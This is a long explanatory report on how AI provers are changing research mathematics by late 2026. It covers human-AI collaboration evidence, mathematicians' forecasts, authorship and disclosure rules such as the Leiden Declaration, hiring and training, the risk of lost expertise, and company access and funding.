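Chess also shows that an activity can survive after computers become better at it than people. Klowden and Tao point out that people still play chess enthusiastically, train with chess programs, use them to revisit old theories, and invent competitions with different amounts of computer help. Avigad finds this "small comfort" because schools don't require children to play chess from kindergarten onwards, and it is hard to make a living as a chess tutor. He thinks music and art may be better comparisons, but those subjects struggle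 for support too.

### Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone. To test for it, researchers would have to give comparable problems to mathematicians alone, AI alone, and mathematicians with AI. No published study seems to have done this for research mathematics.

The closest evidence comes from the first round of First Proof, in February 2026. Groups of amateurs and professional mathematicians built networks of public models, but made much less progress than the companies' internal systems. According to Scientific American, Google said its system had received "absolutely no human intervention".

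Using a better AI system seems to have helped far more than adding human help to a weaker one. But the human groups had only a week, and they mostly organised the models rather than working on the mathematics with them. A specialist who guided a model through a proof might have added much more. The two companies' systems also solved different problems, so combining two AI systems can bring some of the benefit people hope to get from pairing a person with an AI system.

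Some case studies describe closer collaboration. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) reports two months of work with several AI assistants on the errors of Hermite quadrature, a way of estimating an integral from a function's values and slopes. The collaboration produced several theorems beyond what manual work had achieved, but it needed close human supervision. The paper is a good record of how joint work can succeed, but no one gave the same question to the AI assistants alone. The project also dates from early 2026, when public models needed much more supervision than they do now.

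*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system designed for joint work. The system gives a mathematician a shared workspace in which AI agents search the literature, run calculations and try proofs, and it keeps a record of failed hypotheses. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems and find new directions. It also scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time, but that score measures the AI system, not what a mathematician adds.

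Human work seems to have mattered at first in the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's results. Avigad writes that Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began the project in 2024 with her proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The team welcomed AI-written code. Math Inc. contributed in November 2025, then stopped communicating and secretly finished the formal proof ahead of the volunteers, using its AI system, Gauss.

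Gauss built on almost two years of human planning. Math Inc. then used Gauss to verify the related result in 24 dimensions without further help from the team, though the team's earlier work still helped because the second proof builds on the first. The company and the team later agreed to improve the code together, but by then Gauss had done the part that the volunteers had expected to do themselves.

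A proper experiment is feasible but would have to be much larger than First Proof. Suppose AI alone solves 50% of a set of problems and mathematicians with AI solve 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 90 problems in each group. The problems would have to be unpublished, and the referees couldn't know which group had produced which proof. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models, because any advantage for mathematicians with AI might disappear from one year to the next.

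The experiment should also record human hours. If a mathematician and an AI system solve 70% of the problems after 100 hours of human work on each, and the AI system alone could reach the same rate with an extra $50 of computing, the collaboration works but isn't worth the mathematician's time. The hours could still be worthwhile if the mathematician learned something that helped with later problems, but a simple success rate wouldn't measure that.

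### What mathematicians expect

Some mathematicians think the human role in proving theorems is already over. In September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson wrote that "Human mathematicians are forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry. Ono had left academia for an AI start-up, so he has a stake in that forecast.

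Aaronson's claim is about whether people are *needed*, and it may already be true for many well-defined problems. But it is too strong as a description of all proving in 2026. AI had solved only a small fraction of the hardest open problems people gave it, and a person guided its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The "forevermore" is easier to defend, since nobody has suggested why people would regain the lead.

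Avigad took a similar view in March, writing that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can. But he concludes instead that mathematicians should "own" the technology by helping to deploy it and shaping it to their purposes. He asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped to settle P versus NP or complete the Langlands program. Such results would be a reason to welcome AI, but they wouldn't show that people were still needed for the work, and mathematicians can hardly own systems that a few companies control.

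Litt has imagined the most extreme case in a thought experiment modelled on Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. In Litt's version, superintelligent AI has filled a library with every possible proof, so no mathematician could ever write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", because their job is to understand things and the library would be full of things to understand.

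The argument is convincing about what would be worth doing, but it leaves open how people would find the proofs worth reading and who would pay for the reading. Most of the proofs would interest no one, so someone would have to decide what to look for, and an AI might be better at that too. Litt was more specific about the near future. He told Scientific American in March that he didn't expect to be useless in five years and expected to be doing the best work of his life. This was before the summer's results, and he has since admitted that he underestimated the models.

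Klowden and Tao look further ahead, to AI that matches or exceeds experts in every practical respect. They suggest that people could accept such AI as another kind of intelligence and still care most about human mathematics. They compare this to what happened after Copernicus, when people learned that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe but still cared about it more than about other planets. They reject the views that human thought would no longer matter and that it has some special quality AI can never have, the latter because the list of such qualities keeps getting shorter.

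This allows human mathematics to continue even if people are no better than AI at anything. Klowden and Tao also hope that human and artificial intelligence will complement each other, but that is a prediction about ability, which the comparison with astronomy can't support.

Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argued on 4 December in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that people have a permanent role because "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman considers it part of mathematicians' job to change their goals when AI reaches them, which critics often call moving the goalposts. If someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, nobody would object when appraisers lowered its price. Likewise, when proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians should value them less and decide what to value instead.

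He is right that only people can decide what people care about. They could take advice from AI, and might follow it nearly every time if it were good, but the decision would still be theirs. This role is secure but could be small, since a committee could choose a year's worth of problems in an afternoon and leave the rest of the work to machines.

Braverman answers that a community is a credible judge only if many of its members actively do mathematics. He estimates that academic research mathematics in the United States employs roughly 8,000 people, so it isn't a large expense for a country. He also wants people with mathematical training throughout government and industry, because a society can't govern its machines if it accepts whatever they produce.

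If he is right, the ability to judge depends on continuing to do work that AI does better. People learn which ideas are promising partly by trying to prove things and failing, as Gowers did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Employers and funders would have to support that practice even when a machine could supply the proof in an hour. Ben Green, who helped organise a Royal Society meeting on AI in late October, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.

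## What would a long collaboration require of journals, universities and AI companies?

Universities now hire mathematicians largely for the theorems they have proved and published. If AI supplies more of the theorems, universities and journals will have to reward understanding and explanation, and AI companies will have to let outsiders use and examine their systems. By early December 2026 there were many proposals, a few new rules and some funding from AI companies, but the companies still decided who could use their strongest models and how much to reveal about them.

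### Credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of 16 researchers published on 2 June 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the traditional view of credit. Under its rules, credit and responsibility belong to people and "should not be given to automated systems". Anyone who publishes work done with AI remains solely responsible for its correctness and citations.

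Two of the three main companies don't follow the custom of naming people as authors. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has named no people on the results it has posted since May's unit distance disproof, and signs them "OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still names people. In October, dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* alongside academic coauthors.

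David Holmes of Leiden University, a member of the working group, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always bundled several roles together and that a language model can't fill them all. For OpenAI's October papers, the roles come apart like this:

| Part of authorship | Ordinary paper | OpenAI's October papers |
|---|---|---|
| Had the idea | The author | The model |
| Wrote the text | The author | The model, with volunteers now revising it |
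| Answers for mistakes | The author | The company |
| Can answer questions | The author | Anyone who has studied the proof closely |
| Builds a reputation on it | The author | The company |

Timothy Gowers agrees with most of the declaration but didn't sign it, and one of his main doubts is about authorship. His *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* describes an imagined AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes the solutions. Nobody would seriously doubt the proofs, so there would be nothing for a person to take credit or responsibility for. He then supposes that AI also explains the proofs well, and asks why mathematicians should resist such a future. He suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, just as they accept that stars aren't named after astronomers.

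Until then, Gowers would change who gets the credit. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, he thinks the second person should get most of the credit. He compares this credit to the gratitude readers feel towards someone who writes a beautiful textbook. He also recognizes a weakness in this plan, since a later model might write a better textbook for each reader.

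The declaration's rule is easier to defend as a way to assign responsibility than as a way to assign credit. Someone has to correct a false theorem and reply to readers, and it is easier to hold a named person to that than a model. But a person can accept that duty without claiming to have had the idea. According to Torres's summary, Max Lieblich of the University of Washington would instead treat AI like a human colleague, with coauthorship for a substantive contribution and an acknowledgement for a smaller one. That would describe the origin of the ideas more honestly, but the human coauthors would have to answer for everything.

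In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman points out a slower problem that rules about bylines don't solve. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, not the earlier results behind them. If an AI paper uses a person's lemma and a second AI paper uses the first, the second will normally cite only the first. As AI papers make up more of these chains, people will be cited less often, even when the results depend on their work.

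### Disclosure and publication

The declaration asks authors to add a section listing the tools and computing resources they used. The publisher Springer plans to require AI statements with all new journal submissions by the end of the year. But a requirement achieves little if nobody enforces it, as William Kretschmer found on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms.

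Kretschmer calls SODA's disclosure rule vague and full of loopholes, and says that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another team admitted that they had never read their own submission. They wanted to see whether machine-written papers could get past referees, and planned to train their system on the reviews.

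The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, so roughly a third of the total was surplus. Kretschmer's 12 papers are a similar share of his pile, at 29%. One reviewer's pile is a small sample, but this supports his suspicion that AI papers explain most of the increase. Even among authors who followed the rule in good faith, only a few gave enough detail to be useful.

A good rule would therefore have to require specifics, because a referee learns very little from a yes-or-no question about AI when about half of all authors already answer yes. According to Quanta Magazine, Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by", and to state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it they understand. This separates responsibility from authorship and lets someone post a correct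 proof without pretending to have mastered it.

Letting contributors grade their own understanding is the weak point. A journal could check that understanding by asking a contributor to explain a randomly chosen lemma in a short video call. The calls would take time that referees don't have, but they would probably deter people from submitting papers they haven't read.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group of nine prominent researchers, advises AI companies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) proposes two routes to publication. A paper that at least one mathematician fully understands would go through the usual process of preprint, refereeing and talks. A paper that nobody understands yet would go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, preferably one where readers can comment.

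The Leiden working group is stricter: it wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues, and suggests that these might require a human description of the central arguments. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not yet meet such a requirement. Gowers, who has long disliked the journal system, would see it as a benefit if the volume of AI papers made that system collapse. But he still wants some order in how results are published, because badly organised results could be effectively lost.

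Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician working in Vienna, wants authors to disclose their circumstances as well. In her essay in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she states that she has a permanent position, but not in the country where her family lives. She works in a temporary position on a competitive scholarship and has no professional AI account. Both statements would help a hiring committee compare her list of papers with that of someone who has unlimited access to the best models.

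### Hiring and training

Publication lists are becoming a poor guide to ability, since a paper no longer shows that its author could have written it alone. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT want universities to rely far more on talks, interviews and long conversations, while still counting recommendation letters from people who know the candidate well. They also think that hiring committees should value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as much as one proved without it, because the committees are choosing a person rather than a result.

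This is hard to do with many applicants. If 300 people apply for a post and three members of the department each spend an hour with every applicant, that takes 900 hours, or about half a working year for one person. In practice, a department would talk only to a shortlist, and would probably draw it up from the same papers and letters as before. Conversation also favours people who are confident, fluent in the language or already known to the committee. Departments could reduce that bias by giving every shortlisted candidate the same unfamiliar proof to read and discuss.

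Etingof and Gerovitch would add oral examinations to students' supervised written tests. A 20-minute examination for each of 200 students takes about 67 hours, which is a lot for one lecturer but possible for a team. Etingof and Gerovitch would also pass a doctoral thesis that was not the first to prove any result, if its ideas, questions or synthesis were original. A student who spent three years on a problem could still have a thesis if an AI company published a solution in the final month.

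Their most detailed proposal is a small research group that works in rounds:

1. The group meets and discusses a problem, and students take notes.
2. The faculty member who leads the group asks an AI system to respond to the notes.
3. The group checks and discusses the response, with each student taking a different part.
4. The members write up the resulting ideas in a shared document and revise it with comments from one another, faculty and AI.

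The order matters because students have to think about the problem before they see AI's output. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge such a group by the mathematics it produced and by how much its members learned. They don't report results from one, so it isn't clear how well the method works.

In October a group of researchers in symplectic geometry published recommendations on AI for doctoral students and supervisors. According to Torres, the main principle is that researchers must keep the authority to decide which questions matter and must verify every AI result themselves. This limits how much beginners can use AI, because it rules out any argument they can't yet follow. Etingof and Gerovitch advise young mathematicians to learn broadly, master some subjects thoroughly and put collaboration ahead of competition. They also warn them against planning their lives around forecasts about AI.

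There is very little evidence on whether jobs are disappearing. No count of mathematics posts or doctoral applications for this autumn seems to be available, and the application season isn't over. Etingof and Gerovitch write that some young people are having second thoughts about mathematics. András Juhász, the Oxford mathematician who wants public knowledge to grow, whoever makes the discoveries, admits in Proofs and Prompts that he too fears for his job. But he thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the question of what research is for.

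Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians. Donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. Students still attend lectures, although excellent ones have long been online. Mathematicians who leave academia have found good jobs. The first two are fairly strong reasons for the next decade. The third is weaker, because AI may change those jobs just as quickly as academic ones.

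The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes more than 120 new early-career positions in AI-enabled science. The positions cover science in general, so they are weak evidence about the prospects of young mathematicians.

### Who will be able to judge AI's work?

As automated provers improve, universities could stop training people to prove theorems, much as schools no longer teach pupils to find square roots by hand. If Braverman is right that judgement depends on practice, people would then also become worse at judging proofs. Someone whose own arguments have often failed knows where such arguments tend to go wrong and reads those places first. The SODA paper with the empty proofs shows what can happen when even experts read only the polished part. Lean would have caught the missing proofs, but it does not check whether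 a theorem is worth proving.

Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could slowly lead to the same result if fewer people train as experts, as Gowers fears.

The loss would be hard to notice at first. In a hypothetical specialty with 400 experts of all ages, where careers last 40 years and training takes eight, ten people retire each year and ten newcomers replace them. If students stop coming, those already in training keep the number at 400 for eight years. Twenty years after students stop coming, there are still 280 experts, which may not look like an emergency. If universities start recruiting again then, the first new experts arrive eight years later. By that time only 200 of the earlier experts are left, and the youngest of them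 finished training 20 years before.

Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematical expertise to a fire department, which a town pays for even when nothing is burning. They expect problem solving to decline as professional output but want to keep it as training. The comparison depends on people remaining useful in an emergency, such as when experts have to decide whether to trust a surprising AI result with serious consequences. If AI became far better than people at making those decisions too, the case for funding human expertise would rest on the cultural value of mathematics.

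Judgement may also not require so much practice at proving. Critics can judge novels they couldn't have written, and AI tutors might teach people to read proofs well. Nobody seems to have compared students who learned both to find and to evaluate proofs with students who learned only to evaluate them. Since lost expertise takes so long to rebuild, it makes sense to run that experiment before cutting training in finding proofs.

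### Access and control

On 28 August OpenAI began training the internal model that produced its Navier–Stokes solution. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Mathematicians outside the company couldn't use it. Complaints about secrecy over methods predate this model. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's methods in a journal more than a year after announcing its olympiad results.

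OpenAI first approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they chose, with OpenAI's agreement, to form AGMAI instead. Its members include Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, the probability theorist Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support. Gowers has separately disclosed that OpenAI gives him free use of its Pro models and early access, usually by a few days, to some others, but has never paid him.

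More than 600 people answered AGMAI's request for views. On 29 September the group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. Since it didn't expect them to comply, it also made requests about how to release the results. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later, so that release can be compared with the requests.

| What AGMAI asked for | OpenAI's October release |
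|---|---|
| No advanced problems on unreleased models | An internal model produced the results |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Provided for ten of 372 families of results |
| Time and cost for each result | An average time |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | A complete Lean proof for 42% |
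| Thorough citations and readable papers | Many complaints about both, and a promise to improve |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by nonprofits | $5 million pledged through the Simons Foundation |

A week was too short to meet some of these requests, but OpenAI could have published the prompts at once if it had kept them. With the prompts, other researchers could repeat a search on a public model and see how much of the success came from the model itself.

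*Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises AGMAI as also wanting fair access to the technology, so that science doesn't split into ranks. Capucci (2026) takes the same advice to mean that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access than by solving problems themselves. That is probably right for most of the subject, since mathematicians with access could choose questions they cared about and would learn from the answers. But access alone wouldn't prevent a race for famous problems, and it might give referees even more papers to read.

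AGMAI can only advise. Gowers thinks mathematicians have more power than they realise, because companies want to impress them. When mathematicians object that a model can do one thing but not another, the companies take it as a challenge. This influence will last only as long as mathematics brings the companies good publicity. The Leiden working group would rather have public laboratories and computing centres that are fully independent of industry, though these would need a great deal of money to match the companies' systems.

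The companies depend on mathematicians too, because their models learn from published mathematics. The working group wants companies to ask for consent before training on it. Gowers doubts that this is practical when nearly everything is on arXiv. He also asks which of an author's rights a company violates by training on their work, since authors are delighted when people learn from their papers. But a person who learns from a paper usually joins the community that wrote it, while a company may sell what its model has learned.

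The largest joint effort so far is the programme the Simons Foundation (2026) announced on 15 October. The foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI are together committing $15 million in money and resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share is $5 million and that the other two shares are not public. Mathematicians can apply for support for workshops, conferences and other activities, including work on standards for reviewing AI results. The two companies will also give AI tools and computing to researchers the foundation supports.

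A full rewrite of the October papers might take 15,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million, a tenth of the $15 million programme. Money therefore shouldn't be the main obstacle, provided enough of the programme's funding is cash and enough experts want to do the work.

Torres points out that two companies have a conflict of interest because they are helping to pay for the standards meant to govern their own tools. The foundation decides who gets the awards, as AGMAI recommended. But researchers who hope for a second grant or rely on free computing may be reluctant to propose rules the companies would dislike. Publishing every award and each partner's contribution would make this reluctance easier to detect.

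Other donors can pay for some of this work. The trading firm XTX Markets is the founding donor of Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, which has made 29 awards and offers grants of $100,000 to $1 million over one to two years. But the fund mostly supports new tools and research on AI for mathematics, so it doesn't replace a fund for people who digest the results.

### Mathematics without AI

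Some mathematicians don't want to use AI at all, for reasons beyond wanting to do the work themselves. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University and a member of the Leiden working group, blogs as siliconreckoner. His post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* uses a list of objections by the writer Ted Chiang to describe what motivates many of the signatories. The list includes the use of other people's work without permission, exploited labour, wasted natural resources and the concentration of power, none of which better proofs would address.

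The Leiden declaration leaves each mathematician to choose whether to use AI, and adds that keeping to its values may be worth delayed results. Etingof and Gerovitch, who are enthusiastic about AI, also want the profession to respect what they call "AI-vegan mathematicians".

Respect won't be enough if careers still depend on output. Suppose two equally able people apply for a job, one with three papers written without AI and the other with twelve written with it. A committee that counts papers will choose the second. A committee that talks to both at length, as Etingof and Gerovitch recommend, may find that they understand the subject equally well. Weinreich's idea of reserving posts for people who avoid AI would protect the first candidate more reliably, but the department would have to ask how each theorem was proved, which Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to stop doing. It would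 also have to trust the candidate's answer, because no detector can establish that an idea came from a person.

Avoiding AI completely will also become harder as its theorems enter the literature. A number theorist who has never used a chatbot but uses the Riemann hypothesis in a proof now relies on Claude's work. They could instead state it as an assumption, as number theorists did for more than a century.
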